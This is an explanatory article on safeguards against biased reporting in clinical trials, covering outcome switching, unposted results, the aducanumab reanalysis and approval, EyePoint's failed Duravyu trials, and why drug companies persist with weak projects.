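The first safeguard is a dated protocol, the written plan that sets out who can join the trial, what they will take, what the investigators will measure and how many patients they need. If the protocol is dated before the first patient enrolled, the sponsor can't claim afterwards that it only ever meant the drug for people under 65, or that it had always planned to stop the trial on the day the results looked best. But people outside the company can check such claims only if they can read the protocol.

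Registration makes the main points of the plan public. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps old versions of each entry, so readers can see whether a sponsor has promoted a successful secondary outcome to primary. They can also see that a trial took place even if the sponsor never publishes the results. However, a vague entry still lets a sponsor choose how to analyze an outcome. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* (Ying, Ninan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trial in ankylosing spondylitis, a form of arthritis that affects the spine. One of its outcomes was the share of patients whose X-rays showed no progression, but the entry did not specify how much worsening would count as progression. A sponsor could try several cutoffs and report the one that gave the best result.

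Even after defining a precise outcome, the sponsor has to decide how to handle missing measurements, which statistical test to use, which patient characteristics to adjust for and which subgroups to examine. The sponsor records these choices in a statistical analysis plan, often finishing it while the trial is running. If anyone on the team learns which patients took the drug before the plan is finished, the plan can't prevent the sponsor from trying several analyses and keeping the best one.

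Blinding protects the measurements, and it also makes this late deadline tolerable, because the people writing the plan cannot tell which choices would favour the drug. In a trial where everyone knows who is taking what, a plan written in the final month does much less to prevent such choices.

The last safeguard, called intention to treat, is to count every patient as part of the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they kept taking the drug. This prevents the sponsor from leaving out patients who quit, which can distort even a count of deaths. Suppose a useless heart drug and a placebo each go to 100 people, 10 of whom are very ill, and in each group 5 of the very ill and 5 of the other 90 die. If the very ill patients on the drug find the pills hard to take and quit, a sponsor that counts only those who kept taking it can report 5 deaths in 90, or 5.6%, against 10% on placebo.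 Under intention to treat, both groups have a death rate of 10%.

Many published trials lack some of these safeguards. Of the 1,122 trials that Odutayo and colleagues examined, 69% defined a primary outcome, only 28% reported an intention-to-treat analysis, and about 20% were registered in advance. Registration has become more common since then. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* covers 362 trials in gastroenterology and liver journals from 2017 to 2021, of which 69% were registered in advance.

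Before a trial starts, a sponsor that follows all five rules can still choose a weak alternative to compare its drug with, or a surrogate endpoint. After a disappointing result, it can also reanalyse the data and argue for a different interpretation, as the sponsor of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab did.

### Outcome switching in leading journals

Registration also depends on someone comparing the entry with the published paper. In the COMPare project, a team at Oxford did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, guidelines that require papers to report every planned outcome and declare any changes. The team accepted any change that the paper declared. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, report that 58 of the 67 trials (87%) still broke the guidelines.

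That figure overstates the problem, because most of the discrepancies involved secondary outcomes. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. Thirteen of the 67 trials left out at least one primary outcome. On average, each paper also added 5.4 new outcomes without declaring them. The team did not judge whether any of this changed a trial's conclusion. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review, which found that, in the studies that checked, switching favoured statistically significant results in about half of the trials.

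The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA rejected all 31 letters they received. The Lancet published 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days, and the BMJ and Annals of Internal Medicine published all of theirs online.

Some of the editors' replies were weak. The New England Journal of Medicine answered that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which had taken Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial. Both it and JAMA said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although the papers they published included outcomes that had not been planned. The editors of Annals made a better point, that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". Investigators sometimes discover a good reason to change an outcome. CONSORT requires only that they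 declare such changes, and Goldacre's team declared the two outcomes it added to its own study.

The investigators also replied, and Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed their letters in a second paper. One dispute was over PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for treatment-resistant high blood pressure. Its investigators argued that they had fixed their outcomes and analysis plan before unblinding. The Oxford team replied that investigators should fix outcomes before the trial starts and declare any later change. The team had also found that the register listed different outcomes in February and July 2015, and that neither list matched the June protocol.

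The investigators were right that they could not have steered the changes towards a better result if they were blind. But readers cannot verify what the investigators knew at the time, or tell from several conflicting lists which outcomes they had committed to.

More recent studies show that the problem continues. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a 2026 review, cites a 2009 study in which the published primary outcome differed from the registered one in 31% of trials, and a 2017 study of cancer trials in which it differed in 18%. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine*, also from 2026, reports a difference in 8 of 45 trials (18%). The lower rates may reflect an improvement, but the studies cover different specialties.

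Ying and colleagues compared the original ClinicalTrials.gov entries for 150 trials with the latest versions. About 20% of the original outcomes had been removed, and 34% of the outcomes in the latest versions were new. In the half of the sample where they checked definitions, 13% of the original outcomes were completely defined, compared with 75% in the latest versions. Investigators had therefore filled in many details after their trials began, possibly when they already knew the results.

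The researchers also used language models to make these comparisons automatically. The system found 96% of the missing outcomes and 98% of the added ones. It cost between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial, cheap enough that journals could check every trial they publish.

Outcome switching misleads doctors more easily than it misleads the FDA. Journal readers usually have only the paper and the register, but the FDA has the sponsor's protocol and the patients' records, and it can refuse approval. Journals could refuse to publish papers with switched outcomes, but those in the COMPare study mostly did not enforce the guidelines they were listed as endorsing.

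### Results that nobody posts

Sponsors can also avoid an unwelcome comparison by reporting nothing. American law requires them to post the results of most drug trials after Phase I on ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completion. In April 2026, the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under this rule had no results there. It had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) that the agency did not say which years it had examined, or how many of the trials tested drugs rather than medical devices. So the figure cannot show whether drug companies are getting better or worse at reporting.

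The FDA can seek fines of up to $10,000 a day for missing results, but it rarely sends a formal notice (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*). By April it had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and 8 formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. In October it sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). An FDA letter to Duchesnay concerns missing results from a trial of its nausea drug Diclegis in pregnant adolescents.

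## Aducanumab and the second reading of stopped trials

A sponsor that keeps to its planned outcome can still argue about what the result means. In March 2019, Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, its drug for Alzheimer's disease, because they seemed likely to fail. Seven months later, it announced that one of them had succeeded. The FDA approved the drug in 2021 against the advice of its outside experts, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

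### The twin trials

People with Alzheimer's disease have clumps of a protein called amyloid in their brains. Aducanumab is an antibody that attaches to amyloid and helps the body clear it. Biogen hoped that clearing amyloid would slow the loss of memory and other abilities.

Biogen tested this in two Phase III trials with the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE. According to *Monoclonal Antibody Treatments for Alzheimer's Disease*, EMERGE had 1,638 participants and ENGAGE had 1,647, at 348 sites in 20 countries. All were aged 50 to 85, with early Alzheimer's disease and confirmed amyloid. The investigators randomly assigned them in equal proportions to a low dose, a high dose or placebo, given by infusion every four weeks for 76 weeks.

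The primary endpoint was the change after 78 weeks in a score called the CDR-SB. As *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* explains, a clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, then rates six areas, such as memory, orientation and personal care, from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe). The total runs from 0 to 18, and a rise means the patient has got worse. The score is closer to what patients care about than a brain scan is, but it isn't a hard endpoint, because it depends on what two people report and how the clinician judges their answers.

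### Stopping for futility

Both trials included a futility analysis, a check partway through on whether a trial still has a reasonable chance of success. Stopping a trial that is unlikely to succeed saves money and spares patients months of infusions. Biogen scheduled the check for when about half of the participants would have had time to reach week 78, and planned to treat the trials as futile if their conditional power was below 20%.

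Conditional power is the chance that the finished trial will reach statistical significance, given the data so far and an assumption about the data still to come. Suppose a trial is exactly halfway through. Statisticians can express the result of each half as a score, where 0 means no difference between the groups and chance alone moves the score up or down by about 1. The score for the whole trial is:

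final score = (first-half score + second-half score) / √2.

The final score must reach 1.96, the usual threshold. If the first half scored 1.4, the second half must score at least 1.96 × √2 − 1.4, or about 1.37. The chance of that depends on how well the drug works in the second half, which nobody knows yet.

| Assumption about the second half | Expected score | Conditional power |
|---|---|---|
| The drug has no effect | 0 | 9% |
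| The drug does as well as the average of this trial and a weaker twin | 0.4 | 17% |
| The drug does as well as in the first half | 1.4 | 51% |
| The drug does as well as the sponsor hoped when it planned a trial with 90% power | 2.3 | 82% |

In the second row, the twin trial's first half scored −0.6, so the average of the two is 0.4. The numbers are invented, but Biogen's plan used the same kind of average. *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis* reports that the futility analysis pooled the data from EMERGE and ENGAGE. Pooling is sensible if the trials are identical, because any difference in their results is then luck and the average is the best predictor of later results. But if the drug is doing better in one trial for a real reason, pooling can stop a trial that had about an even chance of success.

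An independent data monitoring committee reviewed the analysis and told Biogen that the trials were unlikely to meet their primary endpoint. Biogen announced on 21 March 2019 that it was stopping both.

### One success and one failure

The futility analysis used data up to December 2018, but doctors kept treating and assessing patients until the announcement. When Biogen analysed the larger dataset, the two identically designed trials had conflicting results. The table shows the results Biogen published in 2022.

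| Change in CDR-SB at week 78 | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | +1.74 | +1.56 |
| Low dose, compared with placebo | −0.26 (15% less decline) | −0.18 (12% less decline) |
| High dose, compared with placebo | −0.39 (22% less decline) | +0.03 (2% more decline) |

Only the high dose in EMERGE had a statistically significant effect. Its average benefit was 0.39 points, less than the half point that is the smallest step a clinician can record in any of the six areas. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose did very slightly worse than those on placebo.

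Biogen attributed the two trials' different results to dosing. Aducanumab can cause swelling or small bleeds in the brain, and people with a gene variant called APOE4 are at higher risk, so carriers in the high-dose groups at first received less than other patients in those groups. *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease* explains that Biogen changed the rules twice during the trials. The first change let patients who had developed swelling or bleeds restart treatment and build up to their target dose, and the second raised the top dose for APOE4 carriers to 10 mg per kilogram, the same as for everyone else. Because the two trials had enrolled patients at different rates, 29% of patients in EMERGE received full dosing, compared with 22% in ENGAGE. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* reports that the ENGAGE patients who received the most aducanumab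 responded much like those in EMERGE.

There are good reasons to take this explanation seriously. EMERGE succeeded on its primary endpoint, which Biogen had chosen before the trial and had not changed. The extra data came from patients who were still in a double-blind trial. The futility analysis was a forecast that assumed the drug worked equally well in both trials, which is doubtful if patients in one trial received more of it. Biogen had also changed the doses before it knew how either trial would turn out.

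The FDA's neuroscience office accepted much of this argument. Pink Sheet's *Biogen's Aducanumab* reports that the agency also pointed to an imbalance in "rapid progressors", patients whose disease worsens unusually fast, as a possible reason for ENGAGE's failure. In the agency's view, that failure did not cancel out the persuasive result in EMERGE.

Later evidence also supports Biogen's case. Lecanemab, another antibody that removes amyloid, reduced decline on the same scale by 27% in a large 2022 trial. Donanemab, a third such antibody, also slowed decline, but a fourth, gantenerumab, failed in two Phase III trials. Aducanumab may well have had a small benefit, but nobody could tell from its own trials in 2020.

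### Whether the dose explains the difference

The gap in dosing looks too small to account for the gap in results. If benefit were proportional to the share of patients who received full dosing, ENGAGE should have shown 22/29 of the benefit in EMERGE, or about 0.30 points. It showed no benefit, and its confidence interval extended only to a benefit of 0.26 points. The low dose also did better than the high dose in ENGAGE, contrary to Biogen's explanation, though this could have been due to chance.

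Biogen's analysis of the patients who received the most drug has another weakness, because people who complete a full course of infusions may differ from those who stop, for instance by having fewer side effects. Comparing patients who enrolled after the rule changes with placebo patients who enrolled at the same time avoids most of this problem, but Biogen chose that comparison after it knew the results. Scott Emerson, a statistician on the FDA's advisory panel, compared the reanalysis to firing a shotgun at a barn and then painting a target around the holes.

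Chance is a simpler explanation. The published confidence intervals imply that two trials of a drug with the same true effect would differ by this much about 5% of the time, which is uncommon but not extraordinary. Averaging the two trials gives a benefit of 0.18 points for the high dose. A useless drug would produce an average at least that far from zero about 9% of the time, so the combined result is not statistically significant. A sponsor that runs two trials of a useless drug and relies on the better one raises its chance of a false success from 2.5% to 4.9%.

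Blinding was imperfect too. About 35% of patients on the high dose had brain swelling, compared with about 3% on placebo, and doctors often had to pause treatment or order more scans. Some patients and relatives could have guessed that the patient was on the real drug and given a more hopeful account in the interview. Such guesses cannot fully explain the benefit in EMERGE, though, because swelling was about as common in ENGAGE, where the high dose showed no benefit.

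Tristan Massie, the FDA's statistical reviewer, concluded that there was "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing" and called for another study, according to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals. He was right to call for one, because Biogen had a plausible theory about the dose, and a new trial that gave everyone the full dose from the start would have tested it.

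### How the FDA came to approve it

The FDA was involved in the reanalysis almost from the beginning. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report on aducanumab under its brand name by the staffs of the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, describes an 18-month investigation that covered more than 500,000 pages of documents. Two months after the trials stopped, Biogen's head of research, Alfred Sandrock, discussed the data at a conference in Philadelphia with Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office. Dunn suggested a formal meeting, and Biogen and the FDA then set up a joint working group.

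FDA records released by the House Oversight Committee Democrats list Massie, the agency's main sceptic, among the attendees at the kick-off meeting of this "FDA & Biogen Collaborative Workstream" on 2 July 2019. Over the next year, the FDA and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges. The true number is unknown, because the FDA did not keep a clear record of its informal contacts.

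Some of this contact was reasonable, because the data were unusually confusing, Biogen's staff knew them best, and millions of patients had no drug that slowed the disease. But officials who have spent a year helping a company interpret its data are poorly placed to reject the result. Public Citizen (2020) complained that the collaboration had compromised the independence of the FDA's senior staff and reviewers, which led the agency to review its own conduct. According to the House committees, the review found the contacts appropriate, though they "exceeded the norm in some respects".

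The internal review was more critical of the briefing document for the advisory committee of outside experts. Normally the sponsor and the FDA write separate documents, so the experts can compare them. For aducanumab they wrote one together, which the agency had previously done only for cancer drugs on which there was broad agreement. Biogen could see the FDA's responses in advance, and in October 2020 FDA staff asked the company to move an agency-drafted paragraph into Biogen's part of the document. The review concluded that a joint document was inappropriate when the FDA's offices disagreed so strongly.

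The advisory committee met on 6 November 2020 and voted on whether EMERGE, viewed on its own, was strong evidence that the drug worked. Eight members said no, one said yes and two were uncertain. Ten then voted against treating EMERGE as the main evidence in light of ENGAGE, and the eleventh was uncertain. According to Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong*, FDA reviewers later wrote a long rebuttal of the panel's criticisms, citing early data on lecanemab and donanemab, which were both still experimental.

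Even so, the FDA did not base its approval of aducanumab on the reanalysis. On 7 April 2021, a council of senior FDA experts also gave unfavourable feedback on ordinary approval. Three weeks later, after nine months of considering the drug under the ordinary rules, the agency told Biogen that it would consider accelerated approval, which is based on a surrogate endpoint. The FDA later refused this type of approval for bitopertin. The surrogate for aducanumab was amyloid, which the drug clearly reduced in both trials. The FDA approved the drug on 7 June, and three members of the advisory committee resigned in protest.

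Biogen kept its prespecified endpoint, but the FDA replaced it. Biogen's new reading of the data had not convinced the outside panel, the FDA's statisticians or its expert council, so the prespecified result still had some influence. It lost that influence when the FDA accepted a measure by which ENGAGE, a failed trial, counted as a success. The FDA's close relationship with Biogen is the most likely reason the application got that far, though the investigators did not show that it caused the final decision. The FDA's neuroscience officials may simply have believed the biological rationale and worried about denying patients a useful drug. The FDA replied to the House report that it had based its decision on a scientific evaluation of the data and was already making changes in line with the recommendations, according to Good Morning America.

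### The drug's withdrawal

Biogen priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year and estimated that annual revenue could reach $18 billion. The FDA had approved the drug for "people with Alzheimer's disease", including those with advanced disease, whom neither trial had studied. Biogen staff had doubts about such broad wording, but the company decided not to object.

Aducanumab sold very little. Many hospitals declined to use it, and in 2022 Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, decided to pay for it only for patients in clinical trials. Medicare would have covered more than 85% of Biogen's intended patients. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it was giving up aducanumab to put its resources into other Alzheimer's treatments, and said that the decision was unrelated to safety or efficacy. It also stopped the new trial that the FDA had required to confirm the drug's benefit,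 so that trial will not establish whether the full dose works.

Medicare limited coverage of aducanumab and some hospitals declined to give it, largely because the evidence was weak, and the drug failed commercially as a result. A database that relies on stated reasons would still record its discontinuation as a business decision.

### A missed Phase II trial

In Phase II, a sponsor has more freedom to explain away a disappointing result, because it does not yet need to persuade the FDA that the drug works. In September 2026, Acadia Pharmaceuticals missed its goal in a Phase II Alzheimer's trial but decided that Phase III was still worthwhile (Taylor, 2026, *Acadia misses mark in Alzheimer's but concludes phase 3 'absolutely worth' pursuing*).

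That can be a rational decision, but a miss should lower a sponsor's confidence a lot. The earlier assumptions for Phase II were that 26% of candidates work. Out of every 1,000 candidates, 52 working drugs and 666 useless ones would miss, so a drug that missed would have a 7% chance of working. The chance is higher after a narrow miss than after a clear one, and even a small chance could justify another trial if the disease is common and has few treatments. If Acadia is wrong, it will bear most of the loss, although the patients who join the next trial will also give their time and take some risk.

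### EyePoint's two trials

EyePoint, another American company, was further along. Its drug Duravyu is a small insert that a doctor injects into the eye, where it releases medicine for about six months. EyePoint developed it for wet age-related macular degeneration, a disease in which leaking blood vessels destroy central vision. Because patients can already have regular injections of aflibercept (sold as Eylea), Duravyu only had to show non-inferiority, meaning that patients' vision on Duravyu was not worse than on aflibercept by more than a margin set in advance.

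In August 2026 LUGANO, the first of two identical Phase III trials, missed that endpoint. EyePoint (2026) announced that Duravyu had still been non-inferior in an unplanned, "ad hoc" analysis. This analysis left out 9 of the 211 patients on Duravyu, each of whom had lost at least 15 letters on an eye chart for reasons EyePoint considered unrelated to the disease. No patient on aflibercept had lost that much vision for unrelated reasons, so the analysis excluded only patients on Duravyu.

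If the nine losses were unrelated to the treatment, each was about equally likely to fall in either group, so the chance that all nine would be on Duravyu was about 1 in 512 (2⁹). This figure somewhat overstates the case against EyePoint, because anyone who searches a trial for odd patterns will find a few. But an imbalance this large is still a reason to suspect that the insert, or the way someone classified the losses, contributed to it. Intention-to-treat analysis is meant to prevent this kind of exclusion.

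EyePoint also had some good results. Patients on Duravyu needed 42% less treatment, which matters to them because the treatment is injected into the eye. Bell (2026), in *EyePoint plummets on pivotal data for main drug*, reported that both the company and analysts still saw a path to approval. Investors were less hopeful, and EyePoint lost nearly a billion dollars in market value in a day. The company planned to apply to the FDA in the first half of 2027, depending on the second trial, LUCIA.

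LUCIA missed its primary endpoint in October. BioPharmCatalyst's *Disc IRON Phase 3 APOLLO Win; EyePoint EYPT Phase 3 Failure* (2026) states that EyePoint then ended development for wet macular degeneration. However, according to Yicai (2026), EyePoint's Chinese partner, Betta Pharmaceuticals, said in a notice that EyePoint would analyse LUCIA and the pooled data from both trials before deciding what to do next. Betta also said that it would check whether its own investment in the drug had lost value.

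The second failure did more damage than the first because it tested EyePoint's excuse. If nine unlucky patients had caused LUGANO to fail, an identical trial with different patients should have succeeded. If Duravyu was non-inferior and each trial had a 90% chance of showing it, a given trial would fail 10% of the time, but both would fail only 1% of the time. EyePoint had also said publicly, before it knew the result, that its application depended on LUCIA, which made the trial harder to dismiss afterwards.

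Biogen's theory about the dose did not get such a test before the FDA approved aducanumab. Biogen developed the theory after it had the results of both trials, so neither could serve as a fresh check. The study that Massie wanted could have provided one, as LUCIA did for Duravyu, but the FDA let Biogen sell the drug first. Under the agency's new default of one pivotal trial, more sponsors may try to explain a failed trial with no second one under way.

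## How drug companies decide to stop or continue

Managers at Biogen, Acadia and EyePoint all found reasons to continue after a disappointing trial. Managers in other industries do the same with disappointing projects, yet drug companies stop more than nine in ten of their programmes. Drug company managers may be better at abandoning projects, or they may be just as inclined to continue but face evidence that is harder to dismiss.

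### Projects that run late

Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, tested whether companies continue projects because of what they have already spent on them. Their sample covers 11,228 projects that American companies started between 1985 and 2019, each with a completed Phase I or Phase II trial. They left out trials that missed their endpoints, so that a bad result would not be the reason for stopping. The companies still dropped 31% of these projects.

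That figure counts in the managers' favour. In Cooper's data, industrial companies stopped 22% of their products during all of development, whereas these drug companies dropped nearly a third of their projects after a trial that had gone well. However, success in Phase I often means only that people tolerated the drug. Guenzel and Liu also counted a project as dropped if it had shown no development for more than three years, whether or not anyone had formally decided to stop it.

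A delay in the trial should not make a company more willing to continue. The company cannot recover the time and money it has lost, so it should compare only the remaining costs with the drug's prospects. If anything, a late drug is worth less, because less of its patent protection remains. Guenzel and Liu compared each trial's actual finishing date with the one the company first registered, and found that the average trial finished almost a year late. They also found that a delay one standard deviation longer (roughly 22 months, judging by the smaller effect they report for a three-month delay) cut the chance of termination by 4.4 percentage points, or about 44 fewer terminations per 1,000 projects.

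Unexpected costs had a similar effect. When exchange rates raised the cost of an American company's foreign trial, a one-standard-deviation increase made the company 1.75 percentage points less likely to stop it.

Guenzel and Liu found no link between the delay and the number of doses tested, an outside database's estimate of the drug's chances, or its expected sales. This makes it less likely that late trials had better drugs, which could happen if, for example, a company took longer because it was testing extra doses and learned something useful from them.

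Guenzel and Liu also looked for delays unrelated to the drug. When a hospital takes on many trials at once, it can run short of staff, equipment and patients, which slows them all down. They calculated how much busier each trial's locations had become between the trial's first and last years, and used the largest increase among them to predict the delay. Economists call this measure of crowding an instrumental variable, because it should affect the decision to stop or continue only by lengthening the trial. A one-standard-deviation increase in crowding added almost four months. These predicted delays reduced terminations by about as much as delays in general, even when the measure counted only crowding from trials in other diseases.

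This method works only if crowding doesn't influence the company's decision in any other way. Busy hospitals might, for instance, run better trials and produce more convincing results, though Guenzel and Liu found no meaningful link between crowding and 26 measures of hospital quality. Another weakness is that they measured crowding up to the year the trial actually ended. If the number of trials in an area is growing, a trial that runs late for any reason will show a larger increase in crowding because it has been running for longer. The measured increase would then be partly a result of the delay.

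The sample may also be biased. A company with doubts about a drug may give up during a long delay, so the delayed trials that finish may belong mostly to companies that were committed all along. Guenzel and Liu reduced this bias by comparing projects within the same company and disease area, but they accept that they cannot rule it out.

Delay predicted continuation about twice as strongly when the same chief executive was in charge at the start and end of the trial. The difference narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057), but it fits the common experience that people find it harder to abandon something they started. Delay also predicted continuation more strongly when more of the chief executive's wealth depended on the share price, perhaps because investors treat a cancelled project as a bad sign.

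Persistence had drawbacks, but it wasn't always a mistake. After a year's delay from crowding, companies started about one fewer new project over the following year, compared with a median of four. Six months of such delay also raised the chance that a drug for a rare disease would eventually win approval by 1.5 percentage points, from a base of just over 10%. Evidently, the FDA approved some drugs that companies would otherwise have dropped.

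### Who has a reason to continue

The companies in this sample had 136 projects on average, so most could have moved their money to another project. Guenzel and Liu cite a 2004 study by Guedj and Scharfstein, which found that early-stage drug firms without that option were reluctant to abandon their only viable candidate.

The managers' own incentives can explain this reluctance. Suppose the firm's drug has a 10% chance of approval, too low to justify the cost of the remaining trials. Shareholders would do better if the firm stopped and returned its remaining cash, but the managers would then lose their jobs. If the trials continue, the managers receive several more years of salary and keep a 10% chance of success.

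Investors may not object, either. McMeekin, Lendrem and colleagues (2020), in *Schrödinger’s Pipeline and the Outsourcing of Pharmaceutical Innovation*, point out that a start-up's founders and backers often hope to sell it to a larger company, so they have a reason to play down the risks. They expect "progression bias", a reluctance to end failing projects, to be stronger in small firms than in large ones. If so, large companies that buy in drugs because they distrust their own decisions may be buying from firms that are even more reluctant to stop. McMeekin and colleagues base this on economic reasoning and did not measure how often start-ups end projects.

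Large companies can also create the problem through how they pay managers. *Firm Boundaries and Incentives* (Da Rin, Larson and Testoni, 2025) found that when companies began to reward managers for moving drug projects forward, the managers took more of the company's own drugs into clinical trials, and the additional drugs were less promising.

Peck, Lendrem and colleagues (2015), in *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?*, discuss how companies could decide to stop projects earlier, before the expensive trials. They think the main obstacles are behavioural, cultural and organisational, although better early tests would also help. They want companies to reward good decisions instead of good outcomes, and to treat a well-judged termination as a success. They would also abolish targets for the number of projects that advance, or tie those targets to quality, because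 staff learn to game them.

One objection is that early tests are not good enough to justify stopping drugs so quickly. ipsvirus (2015), in *终止新药研发项目为何如此困难?*, a post on a Chinese virology forum, reproduced the plan with a sceptical commentary. The commentator argued that quick termination would have eliminated some of the most successful drugs in history, such as statins, which failed in their first animal model, and the antidepressant Prozac, which failed its first Phase II trial. But few people remember the drugs that failed an early test, got a second chance and failed again. A company that gives second chances would have to pay for those too.

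### AstraZeneca's numbers game

AstraZeneca twice set out to make tougher decisions within about five years. After some expensive late failures, it put John Patterson in charge of development in 2005. In Pharm Exec's *A crush of Phase III failures triggered an R&D turnaround at AstraZeneca*, an interview from around 2007, Patterson described reviewing all 70 or 80 molecules in development and deciding that the company had to be "much more brutal" about their quality. But he was also proud that AstraZeneca expected to put about 24 small molecules into development each year, up from 9 or 10 in 2001.

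The early safety figures looked good too. In 2000 the company abandoned about 40% of the candidates it was considering for human trials, usually over safety, but in 2007 it abandoned only 12%, according to Pharmafocus. A record 36 candidates entered Phase I that year.

In a 2014 review in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery, AstraZeneca's researchers looked at 142 of the company's projects from 2005 to 2010, about two thirds of which had closed by the end of that period. The table uses the pass rates that BioPharma Dive took from the review. The last row is the product of those rates.

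| 2005–2010 | AstraZeneca | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 59% | 48% |
| Phase II | 15% | 29% |
| Phase III | 60% | 67% |
| All three phases | 5% | 9% |

AstraZeneca passed more candidates than other companies in Phase I and then lost far more of them in Phase II. Lenient decisions after Phase I cannot fully explain this. Out of 1,000 candidates entering Phase I, AstraZeneca would have taken 590 into Phase II, and about 89 would have passed Phase II. A typical company would have taken 480, and 139 would have passed. If AstraZeneca had started with equally good candidates and let through an extra 110 bad ones, about 139 should still have passed. Its candidates must have been worse from the start, or its Phase II trials worse at recognising the good ones.

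Krol (2014) reports in *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* that in 40% of the projects that failed for lack of efficacy, the teams lacked either clear evidence linking the drug's target to the disease or a well-validated animal model. Safety was the reason for more than half of all the closures. The low share of candidates that AstraZeneca abandoned in 2007 was therefore probably due more to lenient screening than to safer molecules.

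AstraZeneca gave staff a reason to be lenient by judging teams on how many compounds they had in testing. Teams could raise that number by developing "back-up" molecules, meant to replace the main candidate if it failed. Mene Pangalos, who joined from Pfizer in 2010 to run early development, said that about half of the molecules the company put into clinical development were back-ups (pharmaphorum's *AstraZeneca now led by science, not commercial milestones, says R&D head*).

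Back-ups are useful only if they don't share the lead candidate's faults. If each molecule has a 10% chance of success, a lead and seven unrelated back-ups have about a 57% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.9^8). If all eight share a flaw, the chance stays close to 10%. AstraZeneca's back-ups were often only slight variations on the lead, and Krol describes a project in which all seven failed because of the same finding in animal safety tests.

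Teams also got around safety problems in trials by lowering the dose until the worrying signs went away, usually to the point where the drug no longer worked, Pangalos said in BiotechDispatch's *'Growing' the company rather than 'protecting' it*. This let the project continue and the team meet its target, but the drug then failed for lack of efficacy. This supports Groenen's point that a biological failure can begin with a company's bad decision.

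### The five questions

After the review, AstraZeneca began to assess projects with its "5R framework", named after the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. *Clinical protein science in translational medicine targeting malignant melanoma* explains the first four. The team needs strong evidence that the target, the protein the drug acts on, matters in the disease. It must also check whether enough of the drug reaches the part of the body where it has to work, show a clear safety margin and identify the patients most likely to benefit. Pangalos described the commercial question as why a patient would want to take the drug, a doctor prescribe it and an insurer or health service pay for it.

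Any drug company could have asked these questions in 2005. The change in rewards may have mattered more than the questions, because a team rewarded for the number of candidates has little reason to answer them honestly. Pangalos said the company had stopped rewarding quantity and started rewarding quality, which he described as a change from "milestone seeking" to "truth seeking". AstraZeneca also reduced the number of early projects and, after Pascal Soriot became chief executive in 2012, concentrated its research on fewer disease areas.

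By 2014 a smaller share of AstraZeneca's drugs was passing Phase I and a larger share was passing Phase II, but the researchers wrote that it was still too early to see real benefits. In 2018 the company published much better results. The share of its candidates that got through Phase III had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016, while the industry average fell from 6% to 4%, according to Endpoints News' *AstraZeneca’s outgoing R&D chief Mene Pangalos reflects on a 14-year R&D turnaround*. These percentages are measured from when the company nominates a candidate, before any human trial, so they are not comparable with the 5% in the table. The Royal Society has since credited Pangalos with helping to improve productivity more than sixfold, but gives neither dates nor a method for that figure.

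### How much the reform achieved

Switching to diseases with higher success rates, which could raise a company's own rate without better decisions, probably explains little of AstraZeneca's improvement. In Citeline's data, the likelihood of approval varies about fourfold between the best and worst disease areas, so AstraZeneca would have had to move nearly all its projects from the worst area to the best to get close to a fivefold improvement. Two of the new medicines that Pangalos cited, Tagrisso and Lynparza, are for cancer, where success rates are among the lowest.

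A more serious rival explanation is that AstraZeneca may have chosen safer targets within each disease. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) pointed out that the company's figures covered well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and that novel biology would be a better test. The first of the five questions partly requires choosing safer targets, so doing so counts as a success for the framework. But it would mean AstraZeneca had become better at choosing candidates, or had chosen easier ones, and not necessarily better at stopping bad ones.

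The dates also make the 19% hard to interpret. Patterson said the company's median development time, from the first formal animal safety tests to approval, had fallen from eleven and a half years to just under nine. At that speed, a drug approved in 2014 would have entered development in about 2005, well before the reform. The 19% must therefore combine the early results of new drugs with the late results of older ones, rather than describe a group of candidates that the company both chose and tested between 2012 and 2016. Lynparza was in development before the reform, and AstraZeneca had written it off. The company's scientists insisted on reviving it after they found that it helped patients with a particular genetic mutation. The question about the right patients may have contributed to that decision, but in this case better judgement meant continuing a project that the company had stopped.

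Luck can also make a reform look effective. Companies reform after unusually bad years, which tend to be followed by more normal ones (regression to the mean). This could explain why AstraZeneca's Phase I pass rate fell and its Phase II rate rose after 2011, since the company had been above the industry average in Phase I and below it in Phase II. It cannot easily explain the company's 19% success rate, because a return to normal would have brought that rate only to the industry's 4% to 6%.

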